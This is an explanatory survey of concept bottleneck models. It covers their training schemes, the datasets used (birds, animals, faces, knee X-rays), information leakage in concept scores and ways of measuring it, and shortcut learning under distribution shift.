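# Concept-based neural models: auxiliary losses and whether learned concepts hold up under distribution shift

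## What concept-based models are and what a concept must do to generalise

A concept-based model is a neural network that first predicts properties people have names for, then uses them to predict an answer. Given a photograph of a bird, an ordinary image classifier maps the pixels straight to a species. A concept-based model first computes a score for every item on a fixed list ("blue crown", "hooked beak", "striped wing") and then predicts the species from those scores. This lets a birdwatcher read the scores as an explanation and overrule any that are plainly wrong. Both uses require the "blue crown" score to track blue crowns, and to keep doing so when the photographs change, but quite often it doesn't. One group of remedies adds auxiliary losses, which are extra terms in the quantity that training minimises, to shape what the network learns.

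The idea predates the current generation of networks. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used named attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Networks that learned the whole path from pixels to answer soon beat both on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, in the form most later work builds on. The field has grown quickly since. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?*, two were from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

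### One photograph, two stages

Take a photograph of a blue jay on a branch and call it $x$. Its label $y$ is "blue jay". Its concepts form a list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ of human-named properties, each usually 1 if the bird has the property and 0 if it lacks it: blue crown 1, yellow belly 0, and so on. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) runs two functions one after the other:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

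The concept predictor $g$ maps the pixels to $k$ scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps the scores to a species. The model is called a "bottleneck" because $f$ receives only these scores, not the photograph. To build one, Koh and colleagues only had to resize one layer of an existing image network to $k$ units and add a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. For birds, $g$ was a large pretrained network (Inception-v3) and $f$ was a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

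The design assumes that, given the true concept values, the photograph adds no information about the species, which Knab and colleagues write as $y \perp x \mid c$. Real concept lists often don't satisfy this assumption. If blue jays and another species share every listed property, even perfect concept values can't separate them, and the concept set is incomplete. The model then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its concept scores, which researchers call leakage.

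### Three ways to train the two stages

Let $L_Y$ be the penalty for a wrong label and $L_{C_j}$ the penalty for a wrong value of concept $j$, and let $i$ index the training photographs. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and fits the label predictor to the true concepts:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big).$$

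So $f$ learns to identify a blue jay from clean binary concept labels. At test time, it receives the predictions of $\hat{g}$ instead, including any mistakes.

*Sequential* training keeps the same $\hat{g}$ but fits the label predictor to its outputs:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

If $\hat{g}$ regularly misses blue crowns in poor light, $f$ can learn to put less weight on that score.

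*Joint* training fits both at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

In a joint model, the species loss also trains the concept predictor. If raising the "blue crown" score on blue jays and lowering it on some other blue-headed bird makes the species easier to tell apart, the species loss will push the scores that way, regardless of what the crowns look like. The weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss sets how strongly the concept labels counteract this. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network, while as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the joint model becomes the sequential one.

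Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on validation data, taking the model with the best task accuracy among those whose concept accuracy stayed high. This gave $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds and $\lambda = 1$ for grading knee X-rays. The bird value worked poorly on the X-rays, where a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ learned concepts so loosely tied to their names that replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

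In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives each concept as a logit rather than a 0 or 1. A logit is a real number that the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ would convert to a probability. Logits of 2 and 4 both indicate a blue crown, with probabilities of 88% and 98%, but they can have quite different effects on a linear layer's output.

### Correcting a concept

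Suppose the concept predictor gives the jay a low score for "blue crown" and the model predicts the wrong species. A person who can see the crown supplies the right value, and the label predictor runs again on the corrected concept values. This correction, called an intervention, needs no retraining and changes only that one prediction.

With logits, a person's "yes" has no obvious numerical value, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, because reporting the crown's colour answers every yes/no question about it. With a linear $f$, moving the logit from $\ell_j$ to $\ell_j'$ shifts the score of species $s$ by $w_{sj}(\ell_j' - \ell_j)$, where $w_{sj}$ is the weight connecting concept $j$ to that species. The weights therefore limit how much a correction can help.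 On the knee X-rays, true values for just two concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, and even that result is optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

An intervention changes a concept's value in the model, not the bird itself. Dyeing a blue jay's head yellow would not make it another species, but changing the crown scores may well change the model's answer. Koh and colleagues make the same point with arthritis. Swelling might predict severe arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling could still make the predicted grade more accurate. So when a CBM switches from "crow" to "raven" after someone changes the size value from medium to large, the switch reflects the label predictor's weights and doesn't show whether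 size separates ravens from crows in nature.

### Two relatives of the bottleneck

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaced each concept's single number with a vector. For "blue crown", the concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for "present" ($\hat{c}^{+}$) and one for "absent" ($\hat{c}^{-}$), both from the photograph. It passes the mixture $\hat{p}\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^{-}$ to the label predictor, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of a blue crown. An intervention sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0. Since the vectors differ from photograph to photograph, they can carry much more than the crown's colour. This is deliberate, so that the label predictor can use information outside the concept set when that set is incomplete.

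Post-hoc concept models are built on a trained network whose weights are frozen. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) use example images from another dataset or a text description to find a direction in the network's internal activations for each concept. They then fit a simple label predictor to each image's position along those directions. An optional side connection from the activations to the label compensates for concepts missing from the list.

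### The data

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets, and their quirks decide what a result can mean.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes, with one non-expert per mark, and they disagreed on details such as whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. The vote also gives every blue jay the same 112 values, even if it is a juvenile or its head is hidden, so the species determines all the concept labels in this dataset.

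AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) shares this feature. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced the dataset, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes labelled by class rather than by image.

CelebA is a set of celebrity face images that grew out of *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). According to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. Researchers use it for different tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only six concepts for a problem with 256 classes because they wanted an incomplete set of concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, used it to classify faces as male or female.

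The tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) dataset consists of scans of cancer tissue. Lymphocytes are immune cells, and high densities of them in a tumour are associated with better patient outcomes, according to *Deep Learning-Based Mapping of Tumor Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Whole Slide Images*. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used the dataset for classifying 13 tumour types, with 185 yes/no concepts derived from patient records: the tumour's origin, the patient's age and gender, and the size of the tumour cells. Nobody can point to a patient's age on a slide, and a tumour's origin nearly restates its type, so a high concept score on this dataset is weak evidence that a model visually recognises the named properties.

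The knee X-rays, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, are the clearest example. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The label is a four-level severity grade. The ten concepts are findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, that radiologists graded on each image and use to set the severity grade. Two knees with the same severity grade can have different findings.

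### How well it works when nothing shifts

The results below are from Koh and colleagues' tests on data from the same source as the training data. Bird errors are the share of wrong answers, and the X-ray column gives root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Species error (CUB) | Concept error (CUB) | Grade error (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) | 0.441 |
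| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 |
| Multitask network | 0.162 | not given | 0.425 |

The bottleneck does not reduce performance on the X-rays, but on birds it lowers accuracy by six or seven percentage points. Joint training recovers most of that with no loss of concept accuracy. The joint model may have learned better concepts, or it may have encoded extra information about the species in the concept logits while keeping them on the right side of zero. A concept error of 0.031 is compatible with either explanation.

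That error amounts to three or four wrong values out of 112 per photograph. Most properties are absent from most birds, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would also be right most of the time. A fairer comparison is with the probe in the top row, a linear classifier that the researchers fitted afterwards to the standard network's activations. On the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct absences, the bottleneck models reach 0.92 and the probe 0.77, so training on concepts clearly helps the models predict them.

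The multitask network predicts both concepts and species from shared features, and it has the lowest species error of all the models. Concept labels help here as an auxiliary loss, without a bottleneck. But the network doesn't use its predicted concepts to predict species, so correcting a concept doesn't change the species prediction.

### Ways the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Four kinds are common in the blue jay example.

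The background can change while the bird stays the same. If every jay in the training set sits in a forest, "forest" predicts "blue jay", but this link is spurious because it holds in the training data and need not hold in a car park. Koh and colleagues argued that concepts should help because many species share a blue crown, so the model sees it against many backgrounds. They tested this by pasting birds onto new scenes. They added that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

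Image corruption is probably the most common kind of shift in practice. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou applied seven types, including blur, snow, fog and altered contrast. Unlike a change of background, corruption may remove the evidence for a concept. If the jay is blurred enough, its crown can't be judged from the image, although a predictor that has recognised the species by its outline can still give the right answer.

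The relations among concepts can change too. In the training photographs, a jay's blue crown always comes with a jay's wings, tail and beak. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make realistic pictures of known birds with one property swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Each property is familiar from training, and only the combination is new. The benchmark has 38,400 of these images, covering 33 species and 32 substituted properties.

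Last, the images can come from a new source. A post-hoc model may learn "blue" or "striped" from one collection of pictures and then apply it to birds. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) describes this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, $P(x)$, differs between the two collections but the meaning of the concept, $P(c \mid x)$, stays the same. Even so, the direction that identified stripes in the first collection may identify something else in the second.

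### What a concept has to do

Asking whether "blue crown" generalises runs together three demands, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The concept should be *accurate* on the new data, meaning that its value is high when the crown is blue and low when it isn't. This is close to what Schmalwasser and colleagues call a faithful concept, which minimises the expected error against the true concept values on the task's data.

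The score should carry no other information. If jays get a logit of 2 and indigo buntings a logit of 4, the score is accurate for both birds, but the label predictor can also use it to distinguish them.

The score should also come from the *right evidence*, which here is the top of the bird's head. On CUB, a concept predictor could recognise a jay by its silhouette and output the standard list of concepts for jays. Because the labels are fixed by majority vote, it would get nearly everything right on ordinary test photographs. Bader and colleagues criticise the original evaluation on these grounds. It used only species from the training set, so it can't distinguish detecting a concept from recalling the list for that species. Their example of a jay with a yellow crown can distinguish the two, and the CBM they test on it still predicts a blue crown.

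These failures can occur separately. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 leaves far less room for leaked information, but the predictor may still be relying on the silhouette. A predictor that uses only the crown may still encode the exact shade of blue, which may reveal the species. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that the inaccuracies they study persist even without leakage.

Different kinds of study therefore test different demands. Measuring accuracy requires concept labels for the shifted images, which are expensive, and this is one reason so many studies use synthetic images. To check whether a score carries information beyond its concept, researchers measure how much information about the label it holds beyond the concept's true value, or convert the scores to 0 or 1 and see how far task accuracy falls. To check whether a score depends on the right evidence, they use saliency maps, which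 mark the pixels that most affect it, or they hide or replace the relevant part of the bird. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) collects examples of such tests. Interventions show whether the label predictor makes good use of true concept values, but they reveal little about which parts of the image the concept predictor relied on. Task accuracy on shifted data, the most common measurement, tests none of the three demands directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned concepts of post-hoc models with meaningless random projections of the network's activations and found that the models could still classify competitively. Given enough random projections, a label predictor can recover the original activations and use those.

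## Leakage: information about the label hidden in concept scores

A model can predict every concept correctly while its concept scores carry extra information about the label. For example, suppose a model classifies equal numbers of blue jays and indigo buntings using a single concept, "blue crown". Both species have one, so the true value is always 1 and gives no clue to the species. If the concept predictor scores every jay 0.9 and every bunting 0.8, and anything above 0.5 counts as "present", concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that outputs "jay" above 0.85 and "bunting" below it also classifies every bird correctly, using only the difference in scores.

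Suppose the photographs get slightly hazier and every score drops by 0.1. The jays now score 0.8 and the buntings 0.7. All the scores are still above 0.5, so concept accuracy stays at 100%. But they are also all below 0.85, so the label predictor calls every jay a bunting and task accuracy falls to 50%, which checking the concepts alone would not reveal.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is leakage, which is information about the label that a score carries beyond the value of its concept. If the scores had been rounded, the label predictor would have received a 1 for every bird, and its accuracy would have been 50% from the start. Leakage added 50 percentage points of accuracy, and the whole gain depended on the haze staying the same.

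### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training rewards leakage. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't separate cats from dogs. The concept predictor can score "fur" slightly above "tail" on cats and slightly below it on dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. This lowers the label loss a lot while raising the concept loss only a little.

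In the bird example, the leak raises the concept loss much less than it can lower the label loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a concept that is present has a loss of $-\ln(\text{score})$. Scoring the buntings 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the average concept loss from 0.105 to 0.164, while the label loss can fall from 0.693 (the loss for a 50/50 guess) to nearly zero. This leak therefore lowers the joint loss for any concept weight $\lambda$ below about 12, and Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used 0.01.

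Sequential training, which finishes the concept predictor before the labels are used, isn't enough to prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to predict whether each digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images, so both concepts were false for every image. A label predictor should therefore have done no better than 50%, but it reached 69%.

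Concept scores can leak label information because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Two images on the same side can therefore get different scores. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the digit images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a simpler account of the same effect, in which the concept predictor projects the data onto a few directions and the projection preserves some of the data's structure. Leakage therefore doesn't need a training signal that rewards it. Sequential training then fits the label predictor to these scores, and the predictor picks up whatever structure they contain.

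The amount of leakage depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, on a small artificial dataset with three concepts, the true concept values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The outputs of a sequentially trained concept predictor reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% for a network with direct access to the input. Passing those outputs through a sigmoid lowered accuracy to 89.5%, with the same data and concepts. High task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts matter to the task. For example, a "tremor" score may predict Parkinson's disease because of other information it contains, rather than because of tremor itself.

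Incomplete concept sets make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and set the label to 1 when at least two of them were positive. They then trained a joint CBM on only two of the three natural concepts, "first is positive" and "second is positive". When these two concepts agree, they determine the label. When they disagree, which is half the time, the label depends on the third number. The best possible accuracy from the true values of these two concepts is 75%, but the joint CBM got above 90% for every $\lambda$ of 0.1 or less.

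The scores for the other two concepts contained information about the missing one. The researchers measured how well each concept's score predicted the other concepts, using the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Because the concepts were independent, a score without leakage should have had an AUC of 0.5 for any concept but its own. The two scores each predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Including all three concepts in the model reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it, since every score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.6 or more.

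Two plausible fixes failed as well. The first added an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck to capture the missing concept and keep it out of the scores for the named ones. The unit's AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, so it did not consistently learn that concept. The second was concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated. On another digit task, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to the others. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $u$ is symmetric around zero, $u$ and $u^2$ have zero correlation, but $u$ determines $u^2$.

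### Why rounding is not a complete cure

If the leaked information is in the decimals of the concept scores, the simplest response is to round every score to 0 or 1, which gives a hard CBM rather than a soft one. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this idea with meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of digit images, defined each concept as whether an image lies on a given side of one plane, and used these concepts to predict whether the digit was odd or even.

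| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from 0/1 values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores always gave higher accuracy than 0/1 values, and with 100 concepts they came within seven points of a network that received the pixels. Accuracy with the 0/1 values still rose well above 50%. Each value indicates only which side of a plane an image lies on, but a hundred of them together locate the image fairly well.

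This may not count as leakage, because a correct 0 or 1 carries no information beyond the concept's value. The experiment shows that a long list of concepts can predict a label even when nobody chose them for it. Under the stricter definition, a rounded score can leak only through its mistakes. Suppose the concept predictor never misses a jay's crown but misses the crown on one bunting in five. Only buntings then get a rounded 0, and a label predictor fitted to these outputs will learn that. The mistakes reveal about 0.11 bits of information about the species, compared with 1 bit in the original example, where the score identified the species completely.

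Havasi and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage because their definition includes independent training, in which the label predictor cannot learn from the concept predictor's mistakes. Rounding the concept outputs of a joint or sequential model does not prevent this.

The price of a hard CBM is accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. One is an incomplete concept set. They propose measuring how complete a set is by the ratio

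$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A value of 1 means that the photograph adds nothing once the concepts are known, and 0 means the concepts are irrelevant to the label. The other cause is that a standard concept predictor estimates each concept separately. "Fur" and "scales" exclude each other, but separate predictions can't express that, while a label predictor with soft scores can learn it. So some of the advantage of soft scores comes from relations among the listed concepts and has nothing to do with missing ones. Their own remedy combines a side channel of unnamed binary concepts with a concept predictor that takes its earlier answers into account.

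### Predicting a concept does not exclude anything else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the leakage in these demonstrations has a single cause in the training objective. Let $z_j$ be the component of the model assigned to concept $c_j$, such as the "blue crown" logit. The concept loss penalises the model when it can't recover $c_j$ from $z_j$. Minimising that loss raises the mutual information $I(z_j; c_j)$, so that $z_j$ contains all the information about $c_j$. No term penalises $z_j$ for containing anything else, so in the worst case it could encode the whole photograph and still minimise the concept loss.

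In statistical terms, training makes $z_j$ *sufficient* for the concept, but a real bottleneck would also make it *minimal*, meaning it carries no other information. Then $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information $z_j$ carries about the photograph once the crown's true value is known, would be zero. In the bird example it is at least 1 bit, because the species can be determined from the score but not from the crown.

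The argument is sound, but it establishes only that leakage is possible. To measure how much occurs, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties from the concept list and looked for them in the model's representation. For each withheld property $n$, they estimated the share of the uncertainty about $n$ that the representation $z$ removes once the listed concepts $c$ are known, $I(n; z \mid c) / H(n)$, where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple scenes whose properties are all known, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The table gives the average percentages for withheld properties that are relevant to the label.

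| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

On MPI3D and CIFAR-10, a CBM retains nearly as much of the withheld information as a network with no concepts, and a CEM retains more. CBMs also retain some information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the representation removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which doesn't affect the label.

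The task results on the simple scenes are stronger evidence of leakage. Every model predicted the listed concepts with 100% accuracy, but those concepts provide little information about the object's shape. Models whose label predictors receive only binary concept values identified the shape with 24% accuracy on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. The CBM reached 99.9% or 100%, so most of its task accuracy can't have come from the concepts.

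Leakage is much smaller in the bird and animal columns, and the differences between models are within the error bars. This is probably because the listed attributes in these datasets largely identify the species, which in turn determines most of the withheld attributes, so little remains to leak. This measure therefore has the least room to show leakage, or a reduction in it, on CUB with its full concept list. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could increase a CBM's error, which they attribute to the correction overwriting leaked information that the label predictor relied on. They propose an extra loss that penalises any information a component carries beyond its concept.

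### Measuring leakage

Until 2025, most evidence of leakage came from comparisons like these, in which a model scores higher than its concepts should allow. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the quantity itself:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label given the true concept values. The second is the uncertainty that remains given both those values and the model's scores. For the jays and buntings, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

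These terms can't be computed exactly for real data, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts plus the scores. Each classifier's average log loss serves as an estimate of the corresponding entropy. They tested the method on artificial data where they controlled the leakage. In each dataset, some input features determined the concepts and the rest could leak into the scores, and they varied the split over 30 levels. The estimated leakage fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings, most reliably with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. The estimate also tended to be higher with 50 concepts than with 200.

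Some of the estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Each classifier's loss overestimates the entropy it is used to estimate, and when the second classifier has many more inputs and little training data, its loss can overestimate by more than the first's. The difference between the two losses can therefore be too high or too low, so the method is better suited to ranking models than to certifying that one has no leakage. The main tests also used scores constructed by formula. Makonnen and colleagues made a preliminary check on trained joint CBMs, where the estimate changed with $\lambda$ as expected, and left real datasets to future work.

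*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) scores two kinds of leakage separately. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the label $y$ than the true concept does, $I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$. Interconcept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$. For example, the "blue crown" score leaks if it carries more information about "white belly" than the true crown value does.

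The two approaches can disagree. If the crown score leaks only the belly value, interconcept leakage is positive, but the conditional measure is zero because it assumes the true belly value is already known. The reverse can happen in the cat and dog example if lighting moves the "fur" and "tail" scores up and down together by more than the small gap between them. Either score alone then reveals little about the animal, but comparing them reveals it fully, so a measure that takes concepts one at a time would miss most of the leak that a joint measure would catch.

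On artificial datasets, Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models with the same accuracy but different leakage, so accuracy can't be used to measure leakage. Their leakage scores also tracked how well models responded to interventions, which suggests that the scores are relevant in practice. CEMs leaked heavily in their tests, as one might expect from an architecture that gives each concept a whole vector. This result agrees with the MPI3D and CIFAR-10 columns above, but not with the Shapes3D column.

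Nearly all these measurements come from test data that resemble the training data, which limits what they can show about distribution shift. In the example of the hazy photographs, the jays score 0.8 and the buntings 0.7 after the shift. The scores still separate the species perfectly, so leakage is still 1 bit, but task accuracy has halved to 50%. If the haze had instead pushed every score to 0.8, leakage would have dropped to zero and task accuracy would also have been 50%. The loss of accuracy depends on whether the link between score and label that the label predictor learned still holds, and the amount of leakage doesn't measure that.

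The amount of leakage also does not show which information has leaked. A "blue crown" score that also encodes wing shape could still work in new surroundings, because a bird's wing shape does not depend on the background. A score that encodes the forest behind the bird could fail when the background changes, even if both scores leak the same number of bits on the training data. High leakage therefore shows that a model's accuracy may depend on something other than its concepts, but a separate test on shifted data is needed to find out whether that dependence is fragile.

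### The case for keeping some leakage

Most papers on leakage treat it as a defect to remove, a view that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) calls "ill-posed and counterproductive" in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Outside benchmarks, concept sets are usually incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. With an incomplete set, a model without leakage can't use whatever else the photograph reveals about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues for benign leakage, in which the extra information is kept apart from the component that an intervention changes.

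Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. The model without leakage was an independently trained CBM. The leaky one was a hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 concept scores. Training the hybrid in the usual joint way made it almost useless for interventions, which the paper concedes. Espinosa Zarlenga then added a loss that substitutes the true concept values into the bottleneck, leaves the other units alone, and penalises wrong labels:

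$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

With a heavy weight on this term, the hybrid reached 73.3% task accuracy, against 47.6% for the independent CBM. Its concept AUC was about the same (93.7% against 93.9%), and it gained more from interventions. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five largest label-predictor weights for each species, about as many as two independent CBMs with different random seeds (4.45). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01.

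The paper suggests this works because networks tend to find simple solutions. If the true concept values are available in a known place during training, using them there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but substituted the true concept values into 22 of its units during training. The network became responsive to interventions, and those units came to predict their concepts with an AUC of about 81%. This result fits the explanation, but other mechanisms could also produce it, so the paper seems right to present the explanation as a hypothesis.

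The experiments show that leakage does not *necessarily* ruin interventions. The extra loss also made joint CBMs with logit scores respond to interventions, and those models have no spare units, so they can leak only through the concept scores. The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Comparing the five largest weights does not measure the combined contribution of the 500 unlabelled units. That contribution must be substantial, because the hybrid beats the independent CBM by 26 percentage points although its concepts are no better.

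The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept scores carry extra information, that leakage can ruin interventions, and that the problems begin with incomplete concept sets. Havasi and colleagues recommend adding a side channel when the concept set is incomplete. They regard it as a cure for leakage, while Espinosa Zarlenga classifies such channels as leakage, so they disagree partly about what the word means.

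One dispute is over whether a model should give up task accuracy to rely more strictly on its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues write that a fall in accuracy "should not be viewed negatively" if it means the model relies less on information outside its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody will use a model that gives up that much accuracy, and that a partial explanation of an accurate answer is worth more. The other dispute is over what "interpretable" means. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the claim that leaky models are uninterpretable can't be tested until someone specifies a measure, and that these models do well on the usual ones. The critics could reply that the usual measures, especially concept accuracy, fail to detect leakage.

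Critics also argue that leakage makes models less safe, because leaked information can carry spurious correlations and interventions can fail when the data change. This criticism matters most for distribution shift, and the defence doesn't answer it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls these concerns legitimate and doesn't try to disprove them, on the grounds that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. That may well be true, but a concept score that depends on the forest behind a bird will still mislead users when the bird is in a car park.

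## Tests of whether concept predictors use the right evidence

A concept predictor can give accurate, leakage-free scores while relying on the wrong part of the photograph. Suppose every red-winged bird in the training set has a black beak, and no other bird does. The predictor can then get "black beak" right every time by using the wing. This can happen even when the score is only ever 0 or 1 and so has no decimals to carry extra information. Errors appear only when a bird has one property without the other.

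### How one property comes to stand in for another

An example training set has 100 photographs, half of birds with red wings and black beaks and half of birds with brown wings and yellow beaks. The new data contain all four combinations of wing and beak color in equal numbers. The "black beak" score in this table depends only on wing color.

| Bird | Training photographs | New photographs | "Black beak" score | Correct? |
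|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, black beak | 50 | 25 | present | yes |
| Red wing, yellow beak | 0 | 25 | present | no |
| Brown wing, black beak | 0 | 25 | absent | no |
| Brown wing, yellow beak | 50 | 25 | absent | yes |

Accuracy for "black beak" falls from 100% to 50%, while accuracy for "red wing" stays at 100%. The average over both concepts is 75%, which does not show that the "black beak" predictions are now worthless.

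The concept loss can't prevent this, because using the wing and using the beak give the same loss on the training photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, explains that networks tend to prefer a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. A predictor may well use a large patch of red instead of a few dark pixels at the beak. This can happen even if the correlation is imperfect. If half the birds have red wings and half have black beaks, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two properties agree in 95 photographs out of 100, so a predictor that uses the wing is wrong on only five.

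Several weaker clues can add up to the same thing. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, consider a model that already knows some concepts perfectly. Suppose $s$ clues drawn from those concepts each occur in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and each gives the right value of another concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. According to their theorem, some predictor can then infer that other concept from the clues alone, with an error of at most

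$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With five clues that each occur in half the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that an image contains none of the clues, assuming they occur independently. Five clues that always occur together cover no more images than one clue, so the formula gives too low a bound when clues are strongly correlated. The bound also shows that such a predictor exists, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

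Koh and colleagues' species-level labels create this problem for every concept at once, since recognising the species is enough to predict them all. Training on these labels even rewards this shortcut, because a jay photographed from behind still carries a label for its belly, which has to be predicted from something else.

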